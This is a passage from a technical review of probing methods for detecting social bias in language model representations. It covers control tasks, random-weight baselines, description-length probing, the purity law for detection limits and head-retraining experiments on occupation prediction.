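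Selectivity works badly when there are few items. The Equity Evaluation Corpus has only 40 first names. A linear head on 768 numbers can easily memorise 40 labels, so its control score would be close to 100% and its selectivity close to zero for almost any encoder. A random labelling of 40 names also agrees with the real one on about 20 of them, give or take 3, so the experimenter should average over several labellings in case one resembles the real task by luck. Holding items out is the better test here. Orgad and colleagues did this with a probe for the stereotypical gender of occupations, adding occupations to the training data gradually so that the probe was always tested on new ones. On pretrained RoBERTa, the probe did no better than guessing.

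Random labels for word types do not carry over easily to whole sentences, because a sentence rarely occurs twice. Many researchers shuffle the labels between sentences instead. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes to tell stereotyped answers from correct ones in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They cite Hewitt and Liang and describe random labels for word types, but the control results they report come from permuted labels on vectors averaged over whole sequences. These probes scored 0.494 to 0.498, where chance is 0.5. A sound test set nearly guarantees that result, and it does not rule out that the real probes memorised particular people, templates or answer words. Their other checks are more informative. For example, a stronger penalty on large weights lowered scores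 by 0.04 to 0.07 without moving the layer where they peaked, which supports their claim about where in the network the information is easiest to read.

This mistake is easy to make because the current literature often omits the word "types" when defining a control task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, and takes high selectivity to mean that the encoder encodes the property. But if labels are drawn afresh for each text, selectivity is just accuracy minus chance, and a head that memorised every name would still have high selectivity.

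A better adaptation uses a unit that does recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the position in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from that reasoning into a direct answer will make the answer correct. Copying from earlier positions succeeds more often, so a probe could score well using only the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that only the position still helps predict the label. The real probes beat this second control by an average AUC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A bias test could similarly shuffle the group labels within each sentence template or each occupation. Anything the head could still predict would come from the template or the occupation.

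Random labels don't detect whether a probe relies on surface words, so that needs a separate baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires two controls, a random-label task and the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the frequencies of strings of three to five characters as such a baseline and also holds out entire types of scenario. A different encoder can also serve as a baseline. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would lead that model into a divergent kind of response, with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. The same probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced those responses reached 0.72, so more than half of the apparent lead over chance was available from the prompts alone. By this standard,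 the encoder gets no credit for Hai and Li's perfect scores, because a short list of the words that mark each group would do as well.

### Encoders with random weights

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) kept the real labels but removed the pretraining. They froze a recurrent network with random weights and trained a head with 1,000 hidden units to tag parts of speech from its vectors. They did the same with pretrained networks, then repeated the experiments with less training data for the head. The table compares the first recurrent layer of the untrained network with that of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The last column shows the results of a simple rule that gives each word its most common tag.

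| Head's training data | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder | Most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

With all the data, an encoder with random weights comes within 3 points of a trained language model. The untrained encoder starts from a different random vector for each word and mixes in the neighbouring words by fixed, arbitrary rules. The mixing preserves enough information for a large head to identify the words and memorise which combinations go with which tags. With 1% of the data, the head has too few combinations to learn from and does worse than the simple rule.

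Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training heads to identify a neighbouring word from a single vector. The untrained network did better at this than every trained one. The trained networks' lead in tagging therefore cannot come from encoding the surrounding words better, and that lead is good evidence that pretraining organised the vectors by grammatical role.

A high score on an encoder with random weights means that this head, with this much data, can predict the label from the text without pretraining. The trained encoder may still contain the information. The evidence about pretraining is the margin between the trained and untrained encoders, which grows in the table from 2.9 points to 20.3 as the head's training data shrink. A margin at only one sample size is therefore hard to interpret.

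One also has to decide which weights to randomise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares a pretrained model with 100 copies that have random processing layers but keep the learned input vectors, one per token. In a test of how well a linear head recovers spatial information from a small language model, the random copies still reached an $R^2$ of about 0.38 at the last layer. The choice matters a great deal for bias because pretraining may already have placed the input vector for "nurse" near the one for "she". A baseline that keeps these vectors would then subtract part of the bias being measured. Redrawing them limits the subtraction to what the text and the head supply.

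Chance is rarely the right baseline in either case. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), random versions of three recent models scored 0.60 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, because random layers preserve similarities between input vectors. The trained versions scored 0.76 to 0.84.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, call a layer biased if gender is easier to extract from it than from the same layer with random weights, by more than a chosen margin. This is a sensible measure of how pretraining affects gender information, but it is too broad as a definition of bias, because an encoder that only tracks "he" and "she" well would meet it.

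### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Zhang and Bowman had to cut the training data to see a clear difference, while Hewitt and Liang had to shrink the head. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort needed to learn the task. Orgad and colleagues later used this measure to probe for gender.

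Imagine a sender who has $n$ texts and their labels, and a receiver who has only the texts. Both can run the frozen encoder. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are $K$ possible labels and the two parties know nothing else, each label costs $\log_2 K$ bits, and the uniform code for all of them has length

$$L_{\text{uniform}} = n \log_2 K.$$

A head can shorten the message. If it gives the correct label a probability $p$, a suitable code sends that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, one bit for 0.5, and 3.3 bits for 0.1, so confident mistakes are expensive. But the receiver has no trained head, and sending the weights would also cost bits. The online code avoids this by working through the data in blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$:

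1. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels with the uniform code.
2. Both parties train the same head, from the same random seed, on those labels. They now have identical heads without having sent any weights.
3. The sender uses this head to encode the next block, up to $t_2$.
4. Both train a new head on all $t_2$ labels, and they continue in this way to the end.

The total length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

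where $x$ stands for the vectors, $y$ for the labels, and $\theta_i$ for the head trained on the first $t_i$ labels. Compression is the ratio

$$C = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 texts with two labels, so the uniform code takes 1,000 bits. Two heads of the same design read vectors from two encoders, A and B. After training on all 1,000 labels, both heads reach 95% on a separate test set. The bits they need along the way differ:

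| Labels sent | Labels already available for training | Head on A | Head on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 60 | 160 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 150 | 300 |
| Total bits | | 350 | 650 |

In the second block, the head on A typically gives the correct label a probability of about 0.76, or 0.4 bits per label. The head on B has learned almost nothing yet and gives it about 0.54. Compression is 1,000/350 = 2.86 for A and 1,000/650 = 1.54 for B. The label is easier to extract from A, although the final accuracies are equal.

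Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large two-layer head. On ELMo's lowest layer, which has no context, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but code length was also higher for the random tags (302 kilobits against 173), correctly indicating that they were harder to extract. Across ten head designs on that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length also separated trained from untrained encoders more clearly. For tagging from the first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained encoder and 95.7% with the untrained one, while compression was 58.8 and 38.5.

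Compression figures from different papers are often not comparable. The first block is always encoded with the uniform code, so $C$ can never exceed $n/t_1$. This limit is 10 in the example above, 1,000 with Voita and Titov's first block of 0.1% of the data, and 50 with the 2% that Orgad and colleagues used. Uneven labels also inflate the ratio. If 90% of the biographies describe men, a head that predicts "male" with probability 0.9 regardless of the encoder's output uses about 0.47 bits per label, for a compression above 2. The ratio can fall below 1 if a head makes confident mistakes on new items, as it did for the unseen occupations above (0.96).

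Some papers also print the ratio inverted. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) divides the uniform length by the online length, as here. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar print the online length divided by the uniform length, but they treat higher values as more gender information, which is right only for the inverse. By their printed formula, encoder A would score 0.35 and encoder B 0.65, reversing their ranking. A reader can usually tell from the values which ratio a paper used, because an encoder from which gender is easy to extract should score well above 1 when the uniform length is the numerator.

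### How large should the head be?

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour small heads. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy, which is to use the best head one can train, however complex. They take the purpose of a probe to be an estimate of the mutual information between the vectors $R$ and the label $T$, meaning how many bits of uncertainty about the label the vectors remove:

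$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a head's average cross-entropy loss on new data, in bits per label, is in expectation at least that large. Subtracting this loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives an underestimate of the information, in expectation. A better head gives a closer estimate, so deliberately weakening the head makes the estimate worse.

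They then argue that a perfect head would measure how much information sentences contain about the label, and nothing about the encoder. An encoder is a fixed function of the text, so it cannot add information about the label that the text lacks. If different sentences always get different vectors, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers, the encoder loses no information either. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentences do.

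Their experimental results come fairly close to this picture. English part-of-speech tags had 3.61 bits of initial uncertainty, which a strong head reduced to 0.23 bits using multilingual BERT and to 0.39 using fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits, which is impossible in theory but happened because real heads learn from limited data. So even results from strong heads partly reflect how easy the information is to learn. Pimentel and colleagues concede this and recommend that future work properly define ease of extraction, which Voita and Titov's code length roughly does.

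They also object to control tasks themselves. A lookup table with no learned weights solves a control task as well as anything can, so maximising selectivity favours heads that are bad at memorising. Yet knowing a language partly consists of memorised facts about words. This is a fair objection to choosing heads by selectivity alone, but a weaker one to using the control score as a warning, particularly in bias research, where a memorised list of names could be mistaken for a property of the encoder.

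Pimentel and colleagues ask how much information about a label is present, while advocates of simple heads ask whether the encoder has arranged that information so that a simple head can use it. The second question is the relevant one for attributing bias to pretraining, because if a biography contains "she", a strong enough head will find the gender in the output of nearly any encoder, trained or not. A linear head is also a realistic choice, since many classifiers put one on top of the encoder.

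Head size matters less when the encoder represents a property simply. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a linear probe with 513 parameters distinguished singular from plural words with a balanced accuracy of 0.919 on a small language model, while a quadratic probe with 131,841 parameters scored 0.917. Head size hardly applies to some newer probes, which take the difference between the average vectors of two contrasting sets of texts and apply it unchanged to other texts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that control tasks don't transfer directly to such probes, and adds random directions as a second control alongside random labels.

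Strong heads are the right choice for testing whether an attribute has been removed. If an employer claims that nobody can recover applicants' gender from stored vectors, the claim has to hold against the best head an attacker could train. A linear probe failing to recover gender would be poor evidence for the claim.

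## How much marked text and how many examples a bias probe needs

A probe's score also depends on how many of the test sentences mention the group. Hai and Li imagine an auditor who must certify that a language model does not encode gender stereotypes. Her linear probe separates pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" perfectly, scoring 1.0. On a more realistic collection, where about seven in ten sentences mention no group, the probe scores 0.70 on the same model. On a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions, it scores 0.55, which is hard to tell from guessing.

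The model is the same each time, so the scores can't simply measure how biased it is. Hai and Li derive how far the score should fall as mentions of the group become rarer. Their result is useful for planning a test, but it implies that the auditor can't learn much about stereotypes from any of the three scores. A small side experiment on occupations comes closer to answering her question.

### The purity law

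The auditor's score is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It depends only on how often the probe ranks a sentence about one group above a sentence about the other, not on where it puts the boundary between the two labels.

Class separation, $s$, is the distance between the centres of the two groups' vectors, relative to the spread of the vectors around each centre. If $s = 2$, the centres are two standard deviations apart along the direction that best separates the groups. In symbols, $s^2 = \Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the centres and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within a group.

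Signal purity, $\alpha$, is the share of sentences that contain a marker, a word like "woman" or "Muslim" that identifies the group. All other sentences are neutral. A neutral sentence still has a group label, because it may describe a woman without saying so, but the theory assumes that its vector contains no information about the label.

Hai and Li also assume that the marked vectors form two normal (bell-shaped) clouds with the same spread, and that the neutral vectors form a third cloud midway between them. To find the best possible AUC, draw one random sentence from each group:

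- With probability $\alpha^2$, both have a marker. The probe ranks them correctly with probability $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.
- With probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, only one has a marker. The other comes from the midpoint, so the separation is $s/2$ and the probability of a correct ranking is $\Phi(s/(2\sqrt{2}))$.
- With probability $(1-\alpha)^2$, neither has a marker and the probe can only guess.

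Adding these up gives the purity law:

$$\text{AUC} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.3$ and $s$ is so large that both $\Phi$ terms are practically 1. Then the AUC is $0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49/2 = 0.755$. Nearly half of the comparisons are between two neutral sentences, and improving the encoder or the probe doesn't help with those. Under the same assumptions, the law also limits nonlinear heads. The table shows the best possible AUC for several separations.

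| Separation $s$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.581 | 0.514 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.647 | 0.526 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.722 | 0.541 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.754 | 0.549 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.549 |

The auditor's three scores fit the bottom rows fairly well. The table also shows why counterfactual pairs can't rank models. Every sentence in such a pair has a marker, so $\alpha = 1$, and the score is nearly at its maximum once $s$ passes about 4. Encoders with $s = 8$ and $s = 40$ both score 1.000.

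### Scores for six models

Hai and Li tested GPT-2 in four sizes, BERT base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which range from 110 million to 7 billion parameters. For each of four attributes (gender, race, religion and age), they built 340 counterfactual pairs, a total of 680 marked sentences, from templates such as "The man works as a nurse". Another 680 sentences were neutral, with "person" or "individual" in the same contexts. To make a test set with purity 0.3, they combined 90 marked sentences with 210 neutral ones, which they labeled at random.

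Hai and Li scored the probes with cross-validation, which splits the sentences into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Random splits could put "The man works as a nurse" in the training data and "The woman works as a nurse" in the test data, so they kept all sentences with the same context in the same part. This made little difference in their design, where random splits raised the AUC by at most 0.011. They expect a bigger difference on natural text, where each group doesn't appear in every context.

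All 24 combinations of model and attribute scored 1.000 on marked sentences, although their estimated separations ranged from 8.3 (gender in Qwen) to 39.8 (age in the largest GPT-2). At purity 0.3, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, a little below the theoretical maximum of 0.755. Hai and Li then predicted the scores at nine purities from a single estimate of $s$ per combination. The median of the average errors was 0.015, and the largest was 0.048, for gender in BERT.

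The close fit is weaker evidence about language models than it looks. When $s$ is large, the law reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha(2-\alpha)/2$, which does not depend on the encoder. Any perfect detector of marker words, even a plain word list, would follow the same curve. The curves therefore mostly confirm that the markers are very easy to detect and that random labels are unpredictable.

Grouping by context also doesn't stop the same marker words from appearing in both the training and test data. Every race pair contrasts "White" with "Black", every religion pair "Christian" with "Muslim", and every age pair "young" with "elderly". Gender has eight word pairs, such as "uncle" and "aunt", but each recurs in dozens of contexts, so any pair in the test data almost certainly appears in the training data too. A probe could therefore score 1.000 by memorising which words go with which label.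 Testing whether the encoder has a general direction for gender would require holding out whole marker pairs, for example by training on seven pairs and testing on "uncle" and "aunt".

*CogBias* (2026) reports a similar ceiling for probes of cognitive biases (errors of reasoning, not social bias). The probes scored 100% for all 30 types of bias and over 99% even at layer 0, before the network has processed any context. The paper suggests that they picked up surface patterns in the text. The probes fell to 50% on shuffled labels, so that control did not reveal the problem.

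Hai and Li recommend ranking models by $s$, or by their scores on mixed sentences at the same purity and sample size. Either is better than comparing perfect scores, though $s$ depends heavily on the wording. When they had a language model paraphrase the templates, $s$ fell by about half, and for gender in Qwen it fell from 8.3 to 2.8, while the AUC stayed between 0.984 and 1.000. They kept only 208 paraphrased pairs, because most paraphrases failed their check that the marker had survived. The plain estimate of $s$ can also be much too high when vectors are long and examples few. In a simulation with 768 numbers per vector, 300 examples and no real separation, it was 3.24. Estimating the difference between the groups separately on two halves of the data reduced it to 0.50.

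The mixed scores are harder to interpret as a ranking. With separations this large, the law gives 0.754 or 0.755 for every model, so the variation in scores between 0.67 and 0.73 must have another cause. It most likely reflects how well each probe learned from training data in which 70% of the labels were random. The scores did rise with $s$ (a rank correlation of 0.85), so they probably contain some information about how easy the markers are to extract, as code length does.

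### The smallest purity a test can detect

A probe that beats 0.5 on a small sample may just have been lucky. If scores and labels are unrelated, and a test set contains $n$ sentences split evenly between the groups, the AUC has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires a lead over 0.5 of at least $1.645/\sqrt{3n}$. For large $s$ and small $\alpha$, the purity law puts the lead at roughly $\alpha$ itself, which gives the detection limit

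$$\alpha \approx \frac{1.645}{\sqrt{3n}}.$$

At this purity the test finds the signal only half of the time. For an 80% chance, 2.49 replaces 1.645.

| Test sentences $n$ | Purity for a 50% chance | Marked sentences at that purity | Purity for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 9 or 10 | 0.144 |
| 300 | 0.055 | 16 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 30 | 0.045 |

These are limits for the best possible probe. In simulations with weaker separations, probes that had to learn from the data needed about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical purity. Subtler cues also require higher purity. With $s = 1$ and 300 test sentences, even a perfect probe needs a purity of about 0.2 for a 50% chance.

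Hai and Li give a different formula in their abstract, about $2.05\,(z_{1-\delta}+z_{1-\gamma})/(s\sqrt{n})$, where the two $z$ values set the false positive rate and the power. It holds only when $s$ is small. For $s = 18.8$, their estimate for age in the smallest GPT-2, it would imply that 300 sentences are enough at a purity of 0.01, when only three of them are marked. The limit for large $s$ is more than five times higher.

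A purity of 0.3 may be too high or too low, depending on the text and on what counts as a marker. *ROBBIE* (2023) counted how many documents in common training collections contain particular descriptive words. In Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, "female" occurs in 3.49% of documents, "male" in 2.70% and "transgender" in 0.30%. Including pronouns and words like "mother" would raise the figures for gender considerably, while counting sentences instead of documents would lower them. At a purity of 0.01, an 80% chance of detection requires roughly 21,000 test sentences, compared with about 32 at 0.3.

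This is why the auditor can't conclude from 0.55 that her model is clean. With a hundred sentences, she needed about 0.595 to reach the 5% significance level, and at a purity of 0.05 even a perfect probe should score only about 0.549. Her test was underpowered, meaning it would probably have missed a signal that was there. To report an absence of signal, she would have to show that her sample was large enough to detect a separation of a stated size. Even then, the result would cover only one kind of probe and one choice of vector.

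Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, repeat an earlier caution by May and colleagues that failing to find evidence of bias does not mean there is none. Tan and Celis's own results show that the choice of vector can matter a great deal. When they tested whether a version of BERT associates male names with careers and female names with family, the effect size was −0.74 with the vector for the whole sentence and +0.67 with the vector for the name.

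Hai and Li suggest measuring purity by counting the marked texts, but an auditor who can count them can also avoid the purity problem by testing only those texts. They mention enriching the sample with marked text as an option, and for explicit markers it is clearly the better one. Suppose a sample of 300 sentences is at the detection limit, with 8 marked sentences from each group. If a probe trained on other data ranks all 8 from one group above all 8 from the other, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 12,870. Testing the same 16 sentences together with the 284 neutral ones gives only a 50% chance of passing a 5% test. The detection limit therefore matters most when the labels come from outside the text, such as from an author's profile, and nobody can list the cues in advance, although in that case nobody can count the marked sentences to measure purity either.

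Showing that one encoder beats another takes far more data than showing that a probe beats chance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, trained linear probes to tell past from present tense using vectors from BERT and from GloVe. BERT's accuracy was about 3 points higher on the largest test set. Detecting that difference with 80% power took more than 1,024 test sentences, and 4,096 were enough. This is a reason to be cautious about ranking models on 300 sentences, although encoders can differ by more than 3 points.

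### Five seeds are not five samples

Training a probe with several random seeds does not enlarge the test set. Hai and Li averaged the scores from five seeds, each of which split the same sentences differently. If the five runs were independent, as an earlier version of their analysis assumed, the standard deviation of the average would be smaller than that of a single run's score by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$.

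To measure the damage, they ran the whole procedure on random vectors that contain no information about the labels, with 1,000 repetitions in most settings. A test at the 5% level should then report a signal in about 5% of the runs. The version that treats seeds as independent reported one in 22% to 37% of them. (The 37% comes from a setting that deliberately repeated sentences; without it the maximum was 32%.)

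Dropping the factor of $\sqrt{5}$ mostly solved the problem, but false positives still ran at 7% to 11% in the ordinary settings. The remaining excess comes from cross-validation, because probes tested on different parts of the data share most of their training data. Their errors are therefore correlated, and the pooled score varies more than expected in theory. Hai and Li multiply the standard deviation by 1.4 to correct for this, which lowered false positives to between 2% and 4%. For 300 sentences, the score that counts as a detection is 0.525 with the faulty test, 0.555 without the $\sqrt{5}$ factor, and 0.577 with the 1.4 correction as well. A single held-out test set makes this correction unnecessary.

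Testing many combinations further raises the risk of false positives. On the random vectors, a set of 24 tests without the correction produced at least one false positive in 83% to 95% of cases. These problems don't threaten the main results at purity 0.3, where even the lowest score, 0.67, is far above all three thresholds. A probe score of 0.54 reported as significant from five seeds and 300 sentences is more doubtful.

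### Layers, larger heads and more training data

Hai and Li repeated the test on every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT. With marked sentences, every layer scored about 1, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. At purity 0.3, the last layer was never the best, and using the best one instead raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.060. The best layer was the first or second in five of the eight combinations of model and attribute. They conclude that one should never use the last layer. This is reasonable advice for finding marker words, but it is based on two small, old models, and the smallest gains are within the noise.

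The best layer depends on what the probe is looking for. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) looked for the direction that best matched a model's tendency to answer "female" or "male" when asked about the person in a sentence. The match improved towards the later layers in all eight of their models. In Llama-3.1-8B, their method selected layer 25, with a correlation of 0.98. The two results are compatible, since a marker word is easiest to recognise near the input, while a judgement about a person's gender takes some processing. A layer scan therefore finds the best layer for a particular question and doesn't show where a model's bias is stored.

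Hai and Li also tried two nonlinear heads, a kernel classifier and a network with 64 hidden units. With 300 examples, the kernel classifier did worse than the linear probe by a median of 0.068, and the network by 0.015. Out of 72 settings, the linear probe detected a signal in 69, the network in 53 and the kernel classifier in 46. The argument for using the strongest possible head holds only when there is enough data to train it. With a few hundred mostly random labels, a flexible head fits more chance patterns than real ones.

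Hai and Li had another reason to expect nonlinear heads to help. If an encoder's vectors lie on a curved surface, a linear head uses straight-line distances, which are shorter than distances along the surface. Hai and Li prove that on a sphere of curvature $\kappa$, the distance a linear head can use is at most $2/\sqrt{\kappa}$. The formula worked well on artificial spheres, but none of the nonlinear heads recovered the lost separation there. Hai and Li's curvature estimates for real vectors are rough, and no conclusion about the language models depends on these estimates.

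Each quadrupling of the training data shrank the gap between training and test scores by only about 12%. The general bound on overfitting halves with each quadrupling, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The probes ranked their training examples almost perfectly throughout. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, each quadrupling shrank the gap by 33% to 40%. With only a few hundred examples, a stronger penalty is probably worth trying before a larger head.

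### Gendered occupations in neutral sentences

So far the probes have only had to detect explicit words for groups. Hai and Li also ran a test closer to stereotypes, using the neutral sentences about 16 occupations, such as "The person works as a nurse". Nine of the occupations are stereotypically male, including carpenter and lawyer, and seven are stereotypically female, including nurse and librarian. Combining the occupations with five templates and two neutral nouns gives 160 sentences.

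They then applied the gender probe, trained only on marked sentences, to sentences about occupations. This is called zero-shot transfer, because the probe had no training examples for the new task, neither neutral sentences nor occupation labels. It ranked sentences about female-stereotyped occupations as more female with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. Qwen scored highest (0.873), followed by BERT (0.818).

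This is better evidence about the encoders than the perfect scores are. In the training data, every occupation appeared equally often with a male and a female word, so the labels did not link nurses with women. If the probe's gender direction still separates nurses from carpenters, the separation most likely comes from the encoder's vectors. The emotion heads in the 2020 study had no such safeguard, so they could have learned bias from their training data.

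The main weakness is the small number of occupations, only 16. Hai and Li report p-values of at most 0.000024, which match a calculation that treats the 160 sentences as independent. But ten sentences about nurses are mostly repeated measurements of the same word. If each occupation is counted once and the AUC stays the same, the p-value for the lowest of the six scores rises to about 0.1 and the one for Qwen to about 0.006. All six models lean in the same direction, which strengthens the evidence, though four are GPT-2 models and all six were tested on the same occupations. The association is very likely real in at least some of the models, but its size is uncertain, and so is any ranking of the models by it.

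Hai and Li also trained a new probe directly on the neutral sentences, with the stereotypes as labels, and it scored 1.000 in every model. This doesn't support their conclusion that the vectors fully encode occupational stereotypes, because the probe could have memorised the 16 labels. Their cross-validation grouped sentences by combination of occupation and template, so a probe tested on "nurse" in one template had already seen "nurse" with its label in others. Holding out entire occupations would prevent this, and Orgad and colleagues' probe did no better than guessing on that test.

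The zero-shot result also undermines the purity law's assumption that neutral sentences contain no clue to the label. In natural text, a sentence about a nurse that mentions no gender is more likely to describe a woman, so its vector contains such a clue. To imitate this, Hai and Li made the labels of the neutral sentences partly follow the stereotypes. At low purity, the score then levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69 instead of falling towards 0.5. On real text, a probe can therefore score above the supposed maximum by using occupations, and a count of marker words understates how much information the text contains about the label.

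### From marker words to people

Hai and Li tested each attribute only as a contrast between two groups, in English sentences built from templates, and did not test combinations of attributes such as race and gender. They assumed that neutral sentences lie between the two groups, which was a fair approximation in 22 of the 24 pairings of model and attribute. The assumption failed for religion in two of the GPT-2 models, where the neutral sentences lay beyond the centre of one group.

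First names are a more realistic cue than marker words, but inferring gender from them is much harder. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, derived a gender direction from nine pairs of explicit words, such as "she" and "he", in four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used each name's position along that direction to predict whether it is mostly female or mostly male. Accuracy was between 68% and 81% for 470 names, some of them ambiguous. A perfect score on "man" and "woman" is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can infer gender from a CV where the name is the only cue. Occupations also shifted the names' vectors, which moved towards the female side after a stereotypically female job, especially if the name was ambiguous.

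Hai and Li state that detecting a marker is evidence about a model's vectors, not about harm. An and colleagues tested part of the connection between vectors and harm by putting different names into the same biographies and asking the models for the person's occupation. For each of 28 occupations, they measured whether names with more female vectors made the correct answer more probable, and whether female names made the model more accurate. Across occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for Mistral-7B. Some of that agreement arises because both measures use the model's answers to the same biographies. The vector-based measure still missed the bias for "nurse" and "journalist", and indicated bias for "physician" and "accountant" where the models' accuracy showed none.

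## Retraining only the head: occupation prediction and coreference

Swapping the name in a biography can show that a model responds to gender, but not whether the response comes from the encoder or the head. Orgad and colleagues separated the two by holding an encoder fixed and changing only the head's training data. When they trained the head on balanced data, its errors almost stopped following gender stereotypes. In a second experiment, they took encoders from classifiers that looked fairly unbiased and trained new heads on the original data, which in one case brought back most of the bias.

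### Biographies and occupations

The main task comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 English biographies from web pages by searching for lines that begin with a name, "is a" and an occupation. The data cover 28 occupations, the largest being professors (118,400) and the smallest rappers (1,406). A classifier has to predict the occupation from the biography without the sentence that states it. The gender labels come from the text, mainly the pronouns, so the data include only men and women.

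For each occupation $y$, the true positive rate gap is

$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{woman}, Y = y) - P(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{man}, Y = y),$$

where $Y$ is the real occupation and $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one. A classifier that used only word counts recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would make an existing imbalance worse.

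Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between the gap and the share of women was 0.85 for word counts, meaning that the classifier was better at recognising women in jobs where women are common. Orgad and colleagues use this correlation as one of their measures. They also add up the absolute gaps over all occupations, because the correlation can be perfect even when the gaps are tiny.

The word-count classifier has no pretrained encoder. De-Arteaga and colleagues got 0.86 with a linear head on averaged word vectors and 0.82 with a recurrent network. A strong pattern from a frozen encoder is therefore weak evidence about its pretraining, as it was for income prediction on the Adult dataset.

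De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried scrubbing, which deletes the person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". The three correlations fell to between 0.71 and 0.74, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. Classifiers could still use words such as "husband" and "women" to guess the person's gender from a scrubbed biography, and they were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

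### One encoder, several training sets

Orgad and colleagues put a linear head on RoBERTa's classification-token vector and trained it on four versions of the biographies:

- the original data;
- scrubbed data;
- subsampled data, in which they dropped biographies of the more common gender until each occupation had as many men as women;
- oversampled data, in which they repeated biographies of the rarer gender to get the same balance.

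They always tested on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

In the simplest experiment, they froze the pretrained RoBERTa and trained only the head. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa and its head together on each training set, froze the resulting encoder, and retrained the head on the original data. The table gives the correlation between true positive rate gaps and the share of women, with accuracy in parentheses.

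| Training data | Head on untuned RoBERTa | Full fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, then head retrained on original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.839 (82.4%) | 0.763 (86.1%) | 0.777 (85.9%) |
| Oversampled | 0.443 (81.5%) | 0.729 (85.2%) | 0.813 (85.6%) |
| Subsampled | 0.158 (83.1%) | 0.319 (86.1%) | 0.704 (85.3%) |
| Scrubbed | 0.814 (80.7%) | 0.704 (85.1%) | 0.714 (85.4%) |

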